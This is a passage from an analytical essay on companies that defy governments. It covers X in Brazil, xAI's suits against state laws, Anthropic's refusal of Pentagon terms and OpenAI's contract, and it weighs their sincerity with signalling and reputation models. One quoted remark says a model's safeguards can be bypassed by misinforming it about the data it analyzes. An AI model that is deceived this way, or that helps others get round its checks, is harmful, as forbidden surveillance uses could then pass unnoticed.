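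X had more than 21 million active users in Brazil by its own count, according to Semafor's *Brazil lifts ban on Elon Musk's X following disinformation fight* (2024). MediaPost's *X To Return Services To Brazil Following Compliance With Court's Demands* reports that X's worldwide daily users fell overnight from 250 million to 230 million, or 8%, and that competitors such as Bluesky and Threads added millions. Most of the fall came directly from the ban. The lasting loss was smaller because it included only people who stayed away or used X less after it returned.

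After about a month, X gave in. It suspended the accounts, named a representative and paid fines of 28.6 million reais ($5.24 million), according to EFF (2024), a digital rights group. The court said X had sent the money to the wrong bank, which X denied. Brazil lifted the ban on October 8, after 39 days.

Musk may have kept his admirers, who could blame the court for the outcome. But the fight is hard to defend as a business decision, because X lost users, paid a fine, and eventually accepted the demands it had refused. Moraes had also frozen the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company, so a government may be able to reach an owner's other property as well as the business that defied it.

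### AI companies that resisted AI rules

On July 10, 2025, the European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind most chatbots. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59*, the EU's AI Act requires developers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" without specifying how, so the code offers voluntary guidance.

Meta announced eight days later that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", that the code created legal uncertainty and that parts of it went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). He also argued that the code would slow AI development in Europe. Several European AI companies, including Mistral, had asked for a two-year delay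 to the act, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. But OpenAI thought the code was workable and said it would sign.

Refusing to sign had few immediate consequences for Meta because the code was voluntary. The company still had to obey the act and would have to show regulators its compliance in another way. Any change in its reputation would be hard to see in its accounts, since nearly all its revenue comes from advertising and few advertisers choose where to spend based on who signed a code for AI developers.

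Musk's AI company, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and has merged with SpaceX, went further and sued three states within seven months.

| State | What the law required | xAI's main objections | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, December 2025 | Publish a summary of the data used to train a model | Forces it to reveal trade secrets and to speak | A judge refused to block the law in March 2026, and xAI appealed |
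| Colorado, April 2026 | Guard against discrimination by AI in important decisions | Forces Grok to adopt the state's views, and is too vague | The state replaced the law in May with a narrower one |
| Minnesota, July 2026 | Stop users from making realistic fake nude images of real people | Also bans lawful images, with penalties of $500,000 per violation | An appeals court suspended the law in October |

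The California case is the weakest. The judge criticized xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted the disclosures the law requires. Their compliance makes it harder to believe that a general summary gives away a company's secrets, though it doesn't settle the constitutional question.

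xAI gained an important ally, the Justice Department, in its lawsuit over Colorado's new AI law. The company said the law would make it alter Grok to reflect the state's opinions on diversity, and warned that a patchwork of state rules would hold back innovation, Insurance Journal's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over State’s New AI Law* (2026) reported. The department joined the case two weeks later. An assistant attorney general denounced laws that make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology", and Trump's adviser David Sacks supported xAI on X, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

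xAI's lawsuit may not explain all of this apparent gain in political standing. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* explains that in December 2025 Trump had already directed the attorney general to challenge state AI laws that the administration thought too burdensome, so the department might well have sued Colorado without xAI. Colorado's legislators had also postponed their law once before the lawsuit, and they might have rewritten it anyway. The replacement, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes, still gives consumers rights when automated tools influence important decisions about them.

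xAI has a serious argument against Minnesota's "nudification" law, but its cause is unattractive. The company accepts that the state may ban the distribution of fake nude images made without consent. It objects that the law also covers images whose subjects agreed to them, and that it doesn't protect companies that try in good faith to stop abuse (ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026)). Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, replied that there are plenty of worthy debates about AI policy but "This is not one of them." The appeals court's order blocking the law is temporary and leaves the constitutional question open (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)).

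Even a final victory there could harm xAI's reputation, because each hearing reminds people of the international outcry Grok caused in January over sexualized images of women and children. A narrower law might have helped the company more than a highly publicized win.

The evidence neither establishes nor rules out a reputational gain for Meta or xAI. Court orders and friendly treatment by officials don't show whether customers or engineers moved toward either company. Researchers could investigate this by asking developers which company's models they prefer, and why, before and after the next such lawsuit.

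### Defending a limit or resisting one

Companies that defend limits on themselves and companies that resist limits use similar language. Uber spoke up for minority riders, Musk for free speech, and Amodei for people the government might watch. The outcome a company wants is a better guide to the type of clash. A company is defending a limit on itself if getting everything it wanted would leave its product doing less than the law allows, and it is resisting a limit if it would be free to do more.

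| Clash | If the company got its way | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | Claude would refuse some lawful military uses | Defends a limit |
| Drug makers and prisons | States could not use the drugs in lawful executions | Defends a limit |
| Uber and New York | Uber could add as many cars as it liked | Resists a limit |
| Coinbase and the SEC | Coinbase could run its exchange without registering it | Resists a limit |
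| X and Brazil | X could keep accounts that a court had ordered it to block | Resists a limit |
| Meta and the EU | Meta could choose its own way of complying with the AI Act | Resists a limit |
| Palantir and the Army | Palantir could compete for a contract | Neither, since it wanted a customer |

The Minnesota case is harder to classify, but xAI is resisting a limit there, even though it could claim to be defending one of its own. It says Grok already has "rigorous protections" against making sexualized images of real people, but the lawsuit is about the state's power to punish it when those protections fail. If xAI wins, it can loosen them later without breaking that law. When any AI company opposes a safety law on the grounds that it already does what the law requires, it is worth asking whether winning would let it stop.

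The classification does not determine who is right. Google resisted a limit when it stopped censoring its search results in China, and most people outside the Chinese government would probably agree with it. A company can also defend a limit on itself that the public has good reason to dislike, as the Pentagon believes Anthropic did.

Uber's riders wanted more cars, and many of Coinbase's customers owned assets that might have lost value if the SEC had won. These customers supported the companies out of self-interest, which may make them more dependable than people who support a company on principle, at least while those interests last. Most of the Americans who approved of Anthropic's red lines got no noticeable benefit from them, and Anthropic gave up business to keep them.

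## Telling a credible stand from a performance

Amodei said that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms out of conscience, while Michael accused the company of seeking publicity. A sincere company and a calculating one could have published the same statement on February 26, so readers can't tell from the wording who was right. Economists approach such problems by asking what someone gave up by acting and who would have been willing to give it up.

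### Costly signals and cheap talk

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence explained how education could raise a worker's pay even if it taught nothing useful. In his main example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart. Reaching education level *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones, who find studying easier, *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a chosen level, *y\**, and 1 to everyone else.

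Reaching that level therefore raises any worker's pay by 1. Less productive workers will not try to reach it if *y\** is more than 1, and more productive workers will if *y\**/2 is less than 1. If the employer sets the level between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers reach it, so education reliably indicates ability.

An act like this is a costly signal. It is informative only if it is harder for the people it is supposed to exclude than for everyone else. If all the workers found studying equally hard, either all of them would study or none would.

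Cheap talk is a statement the speaker can make without giving anything up. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that it can still be informative when the speaker and listener want similar things. A taxi passenger, for example, has no reason to give the driver the wrong address. But an AI company gains customers by seeming principled whether it is or not, so its customers have good reason to discount what it says about itself.

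### When a refusal is informative

Suppose a government tells a company to drop a limit on its product or face punishment. Three amounts matter to the company:

- *R* is the reputational gain it expects from refusing.
- *C* is the punishment it expects, beyond losing the business that the limit rules out.
- *V* is what it gives up by keeping the limit. This is the profit from that lost business, minus whatever the company would pay to keep its product out of the forbidden use.

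The company refuses if *R* − *C* is greater than *V*. A committed company has a smaller *V* than an opportunist because it cares about the limit itself. A refusal therefore distinguishes the two only when *R* − *C* lies between their values of *V*.

Suppose, for example, the government's business would bring either company $100 million in profit. The opportunist does not care about the limit, so its *V* is 100. The committed company would pay $80 million to keep the limit, so its *V* is 20. Both expect a one-in-four chance of a $400 million punishment, so *C* is 100.

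| *R* | *C* | *R* − *C* | Who refuses | What a refusal reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | Neither | No refusal to interpret |
| 150 | 100 | 50 | Only the committed company | Commitment |
| 230 | 100 | 130 | Both | Nothing |
| 230 | 180 | 50 | Only the committed company | Commitment |

With *C* at 100, a refusal is informative only if *R* is between 120 and 200. If *R* is above 200, the opportunist refuses too, because public approval is worth more than the contract and the risk combined. In that case, an observer who thought 30% of companies were committed should still think so after seeing a refusal.

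In practice, companies differ by degrees, so refusing gradually becomes a weaker sign of commitment as *R* rises. For example, suppose three of ten companies are committed and have a *V* of 20, while the other seven are opportunists with values of 40, 60, 80, 100, 120, 140 and 160. When *R* − *C* is 50, four companies refuse, three of which are committed. If *R* rises enough to bring *R* − *C* to 130, eight companies refuse, but still only three are committed.

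A well-known payoff therefore makes later stands less informative. Executives who saw Claude reach the top of the App Store may now expect a larger *R* than Anthropic could have expected in February 2026. But they also saw the blacklisting, and the last row of the table shows that a larger expected punishment can make the remaining refusals informative again.

If the punishment is heavy enough, even a company that cares about a limit will give in, so compliance does not prove that it never cared.

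### What the company expected

The model uses what a company expected when it decided, because only those expectations could have influenced the decision. If an opportunist refuses because it thinks officials are bluffing and is then blacklisted, it was unlucky, and the blacklisting is no evidence about its principles.

Anthropic had good reason to take the threat seriously, because Hegseth had named the penalty and the deadline two days before Amodei refused. If the directors saw even a modest chance of losing billions of dollars, *C* was far larger than any plausible gain from app users. A company with those expectations would refuse only if its *V* was well below zero, meaning it valued the limits far more than the business they ruled out.

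But there was also reason to expect that the Pentagon was bluffing. An official conceded on February 15 that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly because competitors were "just behind" in specialized government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports Michael's later account of a "whoa moment" when Pentagon leaders realized how much they depended on a single supplier. Anthropic presumably knew how much the military relied on it. Amodei called Hegseth's two threats "inherently contradictory" in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), since one treated the company as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential.

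How much Anthropic expected to gain is also uncertain. Its Super Bowl advertisement had just shown that mocking OpenAI attracts users, but nobody outside the talks could have counted on OpenAI signing a Pentagon deal within hours. The best evidence would be board minutes and forecasts from the last week of February.

The model has two further weaknesses. First, a refusal that harms a company shows that it was willing to accept the harm, but not why. One person briefed on the matter told Reuters that the dispute was "an ego and diplomacy problem", and pride might make a chief executive refuse as firmly as principle would. Second, *V* depends on the size of the business at stake as well as on commitment. Government contracts brought in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so even an opportunist in its position would have lost little by keeping the limits. Most of the evidence about its sincerity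 therefore comes from the punishment it risked.

### Six checks

Outsiders can rarely measure *R*, *C* or *V*, but they can look for traces of them:

1. Did the company publish the limit before the clash? It may have chosen a newer one to suit the audience.
2. Was the loss real, and could the company see it coming?
3. Does a contract or a technical control enforce the limit? A company can edit a web page in minutes.
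4. Does its private conduct match its public position? Offers that it turned down in private are especially useful, because nobody was there to applaud.
5. Can outsiders verify what the company agreed to and what its customer does?
6. Did the limit last after it became more expensive, or after the public lost interest?

### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic easily passes the first check because its restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons predated the dispute. Axios reported that a spokesperson was already calling them "hard limits" in the company's usage policy in mid-February.

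Anthropic's loss was also real. In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the blacklisting (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). By then, the Pentagon had found replacements. On May 1 it announced agreements with other companies for classified networks. DW counted seven companies, while Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) listed eight, including Oracle.

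In his February statement, Amodei said Anthropic had also given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That may well exceed the value of the whole Pentagon contract, so the company does sometimes put other aims ahead of sales. But the cutoff pleased Washington, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic would defy Washington on principle.

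Anthropic's contract contained the two limits, but accounts differ on how the company could enforce them. The blog post *A Tale of Three Contracts* (thezvi, 2026), which draws on public and private sources, reports that Claude Gov was trained to refuse some requests, that separate classifiers could block or flag others, and that Anthropic engineers working with the military could monitor queries. Lin found that the company cannot see what the military types. Her finding is better supported because it rests on evidence that the government did not rebut. If she is right, Anthropic had to rely on the model's refusals and on the Pentagon's respect for the contract.

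Amodei himself has little faith in refusals. On February 27 he sent employees a memo, which *The Information* published five days later. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, he wrote that a model cannot detect whether a human is in the loop or whether the data it is analyzing comes from Americans, and that getting around its safeguards can be "as easy as just misinforming the model about the data it is analyzing." He was criticizing OpenAI's approach, but Claude has the same weakness, which helps explain why Anthropic fought so hard over contract wording.

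### The phrase about bulk data

The best evidence of Anthropic's sincerity is its refusal to delete a single phrase. Amodei wrote in the memo that near the end of the talks, the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a reference to "analysis of bulk acquired data". He said the phrase exactly matched the scenario that worried the company most. US agencies can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a profile of almost anyone.

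A company performing for an audience had good reason to take the offer. It could have kept the contract, avoided the blacklisting and announced that it had kept both red lines. Few outsiders would have noticed a missing phrase in a confidential document. Anthropic's refusal makes much more sense if it cared what the Pentagon would do with the data.

This account comes mainly from Amodei, who had a strong incentive to tell it this way. thezvi gives a similar account, in which the department was willing to compromise on other wording but insisted on analyzing large amounts of data about Americans. Some of his sources may have been at Anthropic, so his account may not be independent. The drafts that Amodei and Michael exchanged would be better evidence.

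### The leaked memo and the apology

Other parts of the memo are less flattering. Amodei wrote that the public saw Anthropic as "the heroes". He accused Altman of undercutting public support for Anthropic so that the administration could punish it more easily, and called OpenAI's staff "sort of a gullible bunch". He also wrote that the administration was hostile partly because Anthropic had not donated to Trump or offered "dictator-style praise".

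Anthropic's CEO was clearly thinking about public opinion within hours of the blacklisting. A principled company under attack from the president would also want public support, so this does not mean he refused for the publicity. His memo's insults to OpenAI staff did more damage. *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they angered several people who had sympathized with Anthropic, since many OpenAI employees had signed letters supporting its red lines.

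In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), posted on March 5, Amodei apologized for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He also offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost during the transition and said that Anthropic and the department had more in common than they had differences.

If the memo was an angry outburst, its account of the bulk data offer is also less reliable. Anyone who instead treats it as candid has to accept that the apology was partly diplomacy. Either way, Amodei did not offer on March 5 to give up the two limits, when a concession might still have been useful. The memo was also not very private, since it went to more than 2,000 people and he must have known that one of them might leak it.

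### The case against Anthropic

Anthropic has never claimed that it refuses to take part in war, though some people who downloaded Claude in protest may have thought they were rewarding it for that. Amodei boasted in his statement that the military used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) cites reports that US forces used Claude to help identify targets in Iran even after Trump's ban, because it was too deeply integrated into classified systems to remove.

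This work is consistent with the two limits, so it does not make the refusal insincere, but it shows how narrow the limits are. The surveillance limit protects Americans, and Amodei said he supports lawful foreign intelligence work. The weapons limit is temporary. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and offered to help the Pentagon make AI reliable enough to operate them.

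A company loses little by keeping a narrow limit, which lowers *V* for an opportunist as well as for a committed company. Amodei said that, as far as he knew, the two exceptions had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude. If so, Anthropic had lost almost nothing by keeping them when the Pentagon threatened to punish it. But a company that mainly wanted applause might have picked a broader limit, such as refusing all work on weapons.

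Abiri raises a different problem, which is that Anthropic's published values may not apply to its military models. In January 2026 the company published a 79-page "constitution" describing the values it wants Claude to have. It encourages Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But Anthropic wrote the constitution for general-access models, and told *TIME* that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on it. Abiri concludes that the constitution is "a feature of the consumer experience", and that only the contract restrained the Pentagon.

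His criticism is partly fair, because Anthropic's constitution, its most admired document, does not apply where the stakes are highest. But Anthropic disclosed that exclusion in the constitution itself, and a contract restrains a customer more than a description of a model's values does. The exclusion is therefore a good reason to doubt that Anthropic holds military models to the standards it advertises to consumers, but a weaker reason to doubt the two limits.

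Anthropic's lobbying is another test of its private conduct. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main AI bill already in Congress, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The draft would not have required outside evaluators to hold a license. The government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

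Officials punished Anthropic twice in 2026, so it might sincerely want a judge to check their power. But the same provision would make it harder for a regulator to stop the company from releasing a dangerous model. In his February memo, Amodei listed support for AI regulation among the principles that made Anthropic unpopular with the administration, and the draft makes that boast less convincing. The draft has little to do with surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic has also changed its responsible scaling policy, which ties safeguards to its models' capabilities, so its record on the two red lines does not prove that it keeps every promise.

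The two limits have lasted nine months since the refusal, while rivals took over the Pentagon's business. This may be partly because backing down became more damaging. Even in early March, according to The Decoder, Amodei could not be seen to capitulate "without alienating a core group of employees and consumers". The political scientist James Fearon uses the term "tying hands" for making a public commitment that would be embarrassing for a leader to abandon. Such a commitment makes a limit more dependable, but it also makes the limit's survival weaker evidence of conviction, because an opportunist in the same position would keep it too.

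### OpenAI's Pentagon contract

OpenAI says it has the same two red lines as Anthropic and a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) claims that the company's contract has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. But the contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", a term Anthropic had refused.

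OpenAI published some of the wording and described several other protections. Each has drawn a serious objection.

| Protection | How OpenAI says it works | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons clause | The model will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | Hegseth can change the department's policy by himself |
| References to current law | Later changes in law or policy would not loosen the limits | Almost all the legal opinions that thezvi reviewed disagreed |
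| Cloud-only deployment | Fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself | Anthropic thinks such systems would use the cloud anyway |
| OpenAI's own safety software and cleared staff | They can detect and block forbidden uses | A model may not know whose data it has or whether a human is involved |

Amodei estimated that technical safeguards like these were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". He gave no calculation, and he was attacking a competitor. OpenAI controls its software in the cloud, so it can update its safeguards and perhaps notice misuse, which is a real advantage over a model installed on the Pentagon's own systems. But it could do little about a use that the Pentagon considers lawful if the contract required OpenAI to allow that use. OpenAI and the department apparently expect the software's refusals to stand, according to thezvi, but the published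 wording does not settle whether they would.

The deal caused an immediate backlash, including uninstalls and letters from staff. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI researcher, wrote publicly that he did not think "this deal was worth it". *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Altman told employees the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI had started negotiating only two days before signing.

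On March 2, three days after the deal, OpenAI announced an amendment. The new wording forbids the Pentagon to intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data that it buys. The National Security Agency and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the surveillance language "a significant improvement" but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons.

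Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, also thought the amendment was an improvement, if both sides acted in good faith. In comments that thezvi reproduces, he then imagined how an "evil" Pentagon lawyer might evade it. The amendment refers to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which defines surveillance as intercepting communications, so the lawyer could argue that searching purchased location records is not surveillance. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest continuous activity, so a single search for everyone who visited a certain mosque and then booked a trip to New York might be allowed. Words like "intentionally" and "deliberate" also leave room for surveillance that officials describe as incidental.

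The amendment complicates both companies' accounts. On Monday the Pentagon accepted a restriction on purchased data from OpenAI, but by Amodei's account it had rejected one from Anthropic the week before. OpenAI's wording may be weaker than it looks, leaving a loophole for the lawyer Carson imagined, or officials may have objected more to Anthropic than to the restriction.

OpenAI's position is less credible than Anthropic's by the six checks. Altman told staff about the shared red lines only around the time of the deal, and the company gained a contract instead of losing one. OpenAI strengthened the surveillance limit after customers and employees complained, which suggests that it responds to pressure but doesn't show how much it cared beforehand. Still, a limit adopted under pressure can work as well as any other if it is enforceable, and the public had good reason to welcome the amendment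 whatever OpenAI's motives were.

### Which contract did OpenAI sign?

Outsiders have struggled to verify any of this. Warren complained in July that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails". The Intercept, a news site, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages about the Pentagon's agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that many pages are heavily redacted and that only one of the contracts covers work on classified networks.

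An expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon asks for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate paper shows that OpenAI agreed to some form of the expanded version on February 6, three weeks before the deal that caused the backlash. OpenAI says that the document containing the phrase is a draft, that the company rejected the phrase and that the Pentagon removed it. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that he had requested only final contracts and that nobody had marked the document as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed version. Hours later, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told him to disregard the confirmation while the Pentagon investigated.

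If OpenAI is telling the truth, the episode counts in its favor, because it privately resisted a demand for compliance when nobody would reward it for doing so. If the lawyer's first answer was right, OpenAI agreed to weaken the refusals it presents as a safeguard. The signed contract would settle the question, and OpenAI could ask the Pentagon to release the relevant page.

Anthropic's position is easier to check, mainly because the company went to court. The lawsuits put Amodei's emails and Michael's memorandum into the record, and a judge tested the company's claims against the government's. But nobody outside the government can tell whether the military kept to the two limits while using Claude.

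### The case for negotiating quietly

OpenAI argues that its approach was better for everyone. It says it wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI companies, asked the Pentagon to offer all of them the same terms, and urged it to settle with Anthropic. OpenAI also told the government it should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

There are good general reasons to keep such talks private. An official can concede a point in private without appearing to take orders from a company. A supplier that stays involved can influence how the military uses its product, whereas a supplier that leaves may be replaced by one that sets no limits. If Lin is right that the government punished Anthropic for speaking out, a quiet refusal would also have done the company much less harm. Michael was still describing the two sides as "very close" on March 4, the day the memo leaked.

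In the model, a quiet refusal is the most convincing kind. With no audience, *R* is close to zero, so only a company that values the limit would accept a loss to keep it. But outsiders cannot see a quiet refusal, so a company that is bargaining hard in private looks the same to them as one that has given in. Its employees have to take its word that it has not.

OpenAI's experience also weakens its case, because the rushed private talks produced the original deal and the stronger surveillance clause came only after a public outcry. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton School, told Fortune that the other AI companies could have "closed ranks" with Anthropic but instead let the administration play them off against one another. A joint refusal might have been hard to arrange, since OpenAI believed antitrust law prevented it from comparing terms with Anthropic.

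A company can negotiate privately and still get some of the benefits of a public stand by letting others inspect the result. Some OpenAI employees and independent analysts asked for outside lawyers to read the full contract and share their analysis with concerned staff. Lawyers with security clearances could do this without publishing anything secret. A company that refuses such a review should expect people to give its assurances little weight.

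### Google's weapons exclusion

Google's promise not to build AI for weapons, made in June 2018 after employees protested Project Maven, lasted six years and eight months. On February 4, 2025, the company removed its whole list of applications that it would not pursue. In a blog post, the Google executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but it does not rule out weapons.

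Five months later, Google signed a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, and in May 2026 it was among the companies cleared to put AI on classified networks.

In 2018 Google gave up a $9 million contract that thousands of its employees were demanding it drop. By 2025 military AI was a much larger market, Google's main competitors were entering it, and the protests had faded. In the model's terms, *V* had risen and *R* had fallen, which would explain why Google abandoned its stand. This fits the definition of a performative stand, one that a company drops once it becomes expensive. Some of the people who wrote the 2018 principles may have been sincere, but companies change their leaders and plans, and Google had kept the power to rewrite the principles at any time.

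Anthropic's limits were better protected than Google's principles because they were in a signed contract, which neither the company nor the Pentagon could change alone. That protection ends with the contract, and Anthropic can revise its usage policy for future customers as easily as Google revised its principles. The weapons limit is especially open to revision because Anthropic has said it depends on how reliable the models are. If the company published the test a model must pass before it would lift the limit, outsiders could tell whether it did so for technical or commercial reasons.

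### Apple in China and Britain

Apple's later record shows the risk of generalizing from one stand. A year after its dispute with the FBI, it removed apps from its Chinese store that people used to get around censorship. In 2018 it moved Chinese customers' iCloud data to a data center run by a state-owned company and began storing the encryption keys in China, where the authorities could demand data under Chinese law alone. In 2024 it removed WhatsApp, Signal and other messaging apps from the Chinese store on the government's orders. Apple said it has to follow the law in every country where it operates.

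These concessions do not prove that Tim Cook was insincere in 2016. In the United States, Apple could challenge the order before an independent judge. It had no such protection in China, where it earned about a fifth of its revenue and assembled most of its iPhones. The expected punishment for refusing was so large that even a company that cared deeply about privacy might have given in. But Apple's customers did learn that it would compromise on privacy under enough pressure, and that China could apply that pressure.

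In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to data protected by Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts most iCloud data so that even Apple cannot read it. The order reportedly covered users worldwide. British law forbade Apple to disclose the order, so at first the company could not expect public praise for opposing it.

*The Washington Post* reported the order on February 7. Two weeks later, Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain and repeated that it would never build a back door into its products. It also challenged the order before a British tribunal. In August the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said Britain had dropped its demand. But in October newspapers reported a new order limited to British users.

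Apple passed its own test by withdrawing its strongest privacy protection from British customers instead of secretly weakening it for everyone. It gave up a selling point in Britain to do so. Yet those customers' iCloud backups became easier for the police to obtain. A company can keep its word while the people it promised to protect end up with less protection, so anyone checking whether a limit has lasted needs to check both what the company did and how well those people are still protected.

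## How the payoff changes incentives to keep safety commitments

The Pentagon dispute rewarded Anthropic for keeping two limits that a newspaper could explain in a sentence. An AI company's safety commitments are its public promises to test, restrict, delay or withhold a model under stated conditions. Most are harder to explain than those two limits, and customers rarely learn whether the company keeps them. Economists have models for two possible effects of rewarding one kind of promise. The reward might make a company more careful with all its promises, but it might also lead the company to favor the ones people notice.

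### Reputation as a bond

Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) that a seller may keep a promise about quality that no court can enforce because customers stop buying from sellers that cheat them. A seller that charges more than a good product costs to make earns a steady profit by staying honest. That future profit works like a bond, a deposit the seller loses if it breaks its word.

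Suppose that customers who value the promise bring in a profit of *m* each year, that breaking the promise once brings a gain of *g*, and that the interest rate is *r*. A yearly profit of *m*, starting next year and continuing forever, is worth *m*/*r* today. The seller keeps the promise if

*m*/*r* > *g*

For example, a laboratory could gain $1 billion by skipping a promised safeguard and releasing a model early. Customers who bring in $200 million a year would leave if they found out. At an interest rate of 10%, their future business is worth $2 billion, so the laboratory keeps its promise.

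This assumes that the business lasts forever and that customers always find out. Let *s* be the chance that the laboratory still has a business worth protecting from one year to the next, and *d* the chance that customers discover the breach. The condition becomes

*d* × *m* × *s*/(1 + *r* − *s*) > *g*

| Chance of keeping its position each year (*s*) | Chance of discovery (*d*) | Future profit at stake | What the laboratory does |
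|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $2,000 million | Keeps the promise |
| 100% | 40% | $800 million | Breaks it |
| 90% | 100% | $900 million | Breaks it |
| 80% | 100% | $533 million | Breaks it |

A 10% yearly risk of losing its position is enough to change the laboratory's decision.

Klein and Leffler also used the model to explain why companies spend so much on advertising and other things they cannot resell. A company that has spent heavily on its name has more to lose by cheating. Anthropic's blacklisting may have had a similar effect. If the dispute won it customers who trust it, *m* went up, and the company had more to lose by breaking a promise. This is the best argument that a reputational payoff improves safety.

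### What shortens the horizon in an AI race

A laboratory has a low *s* if it fears that a rival will soon overtake it. Anthropic has told investors that it fears this. In the thezvi blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's October prospectus that its core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. He also put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. A company with commitments that large needs its sales to keep growing, which makes it harder to hold back a product.

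Customers also have trouble punishing some broken promises. In Klein and Leffler's model, customers learn about quality by using the product. A business would probably find out if Claude leaked its files or wrote bad code, but it would not notice that Anthropic had weakened its defenses against model theft until someone stole a model, and the people harmed might never have used Claude. Reputation therefore gives a company more reason to keep promises about reliability and privacy than promises about rare disasters.

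A company also cannot lose more than it is worth. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The prospect of losing customers, or even going bankrupt, does little to deter harm on that scale.

### Visible promises and hidden work

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied the opposite danger in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). They considered an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus for the measured tasks makes the employee work harder on them and neglect the rest. Paying teachers by test scores, for example, may lead them to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking. If the tasks compete for the same effort and the employer needs both kinds done, a flat wage with no bonus can be better.

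The public is in the employer's position when it rewards a laboratory. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon was public, but few outsiders can see whether a laboratory searches its records for signs that a model is misbehaving, or admits when a model has reached a dangerous level of ability.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 safety staff, with 50 on visible work and 50 on hidden work. Suppose also that its safety is the product of the two numbers, because a weakness in either kind of work undermines the other. Its safety score is 50 × 50, or 2,500. If public approval then leads it to hire ten more safety staff and assign 80 people to visible work and 30 to hidden work, its score falls to 80 × 30, or 2,400, even though it is spending more on safety.

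The model depends on the two kinds of work competing for staff, money or executives' attention, but they may not compete much. Defending two contract terms takes few engineers, and a good reputation may attract people who want to do the hidden work. Employees can also see much of what customers cannot, and some will quit over it, as Coxon did. A laboratory that worries more about losing researchers than app users will neglect the hidden work less than the model predicts.

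### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

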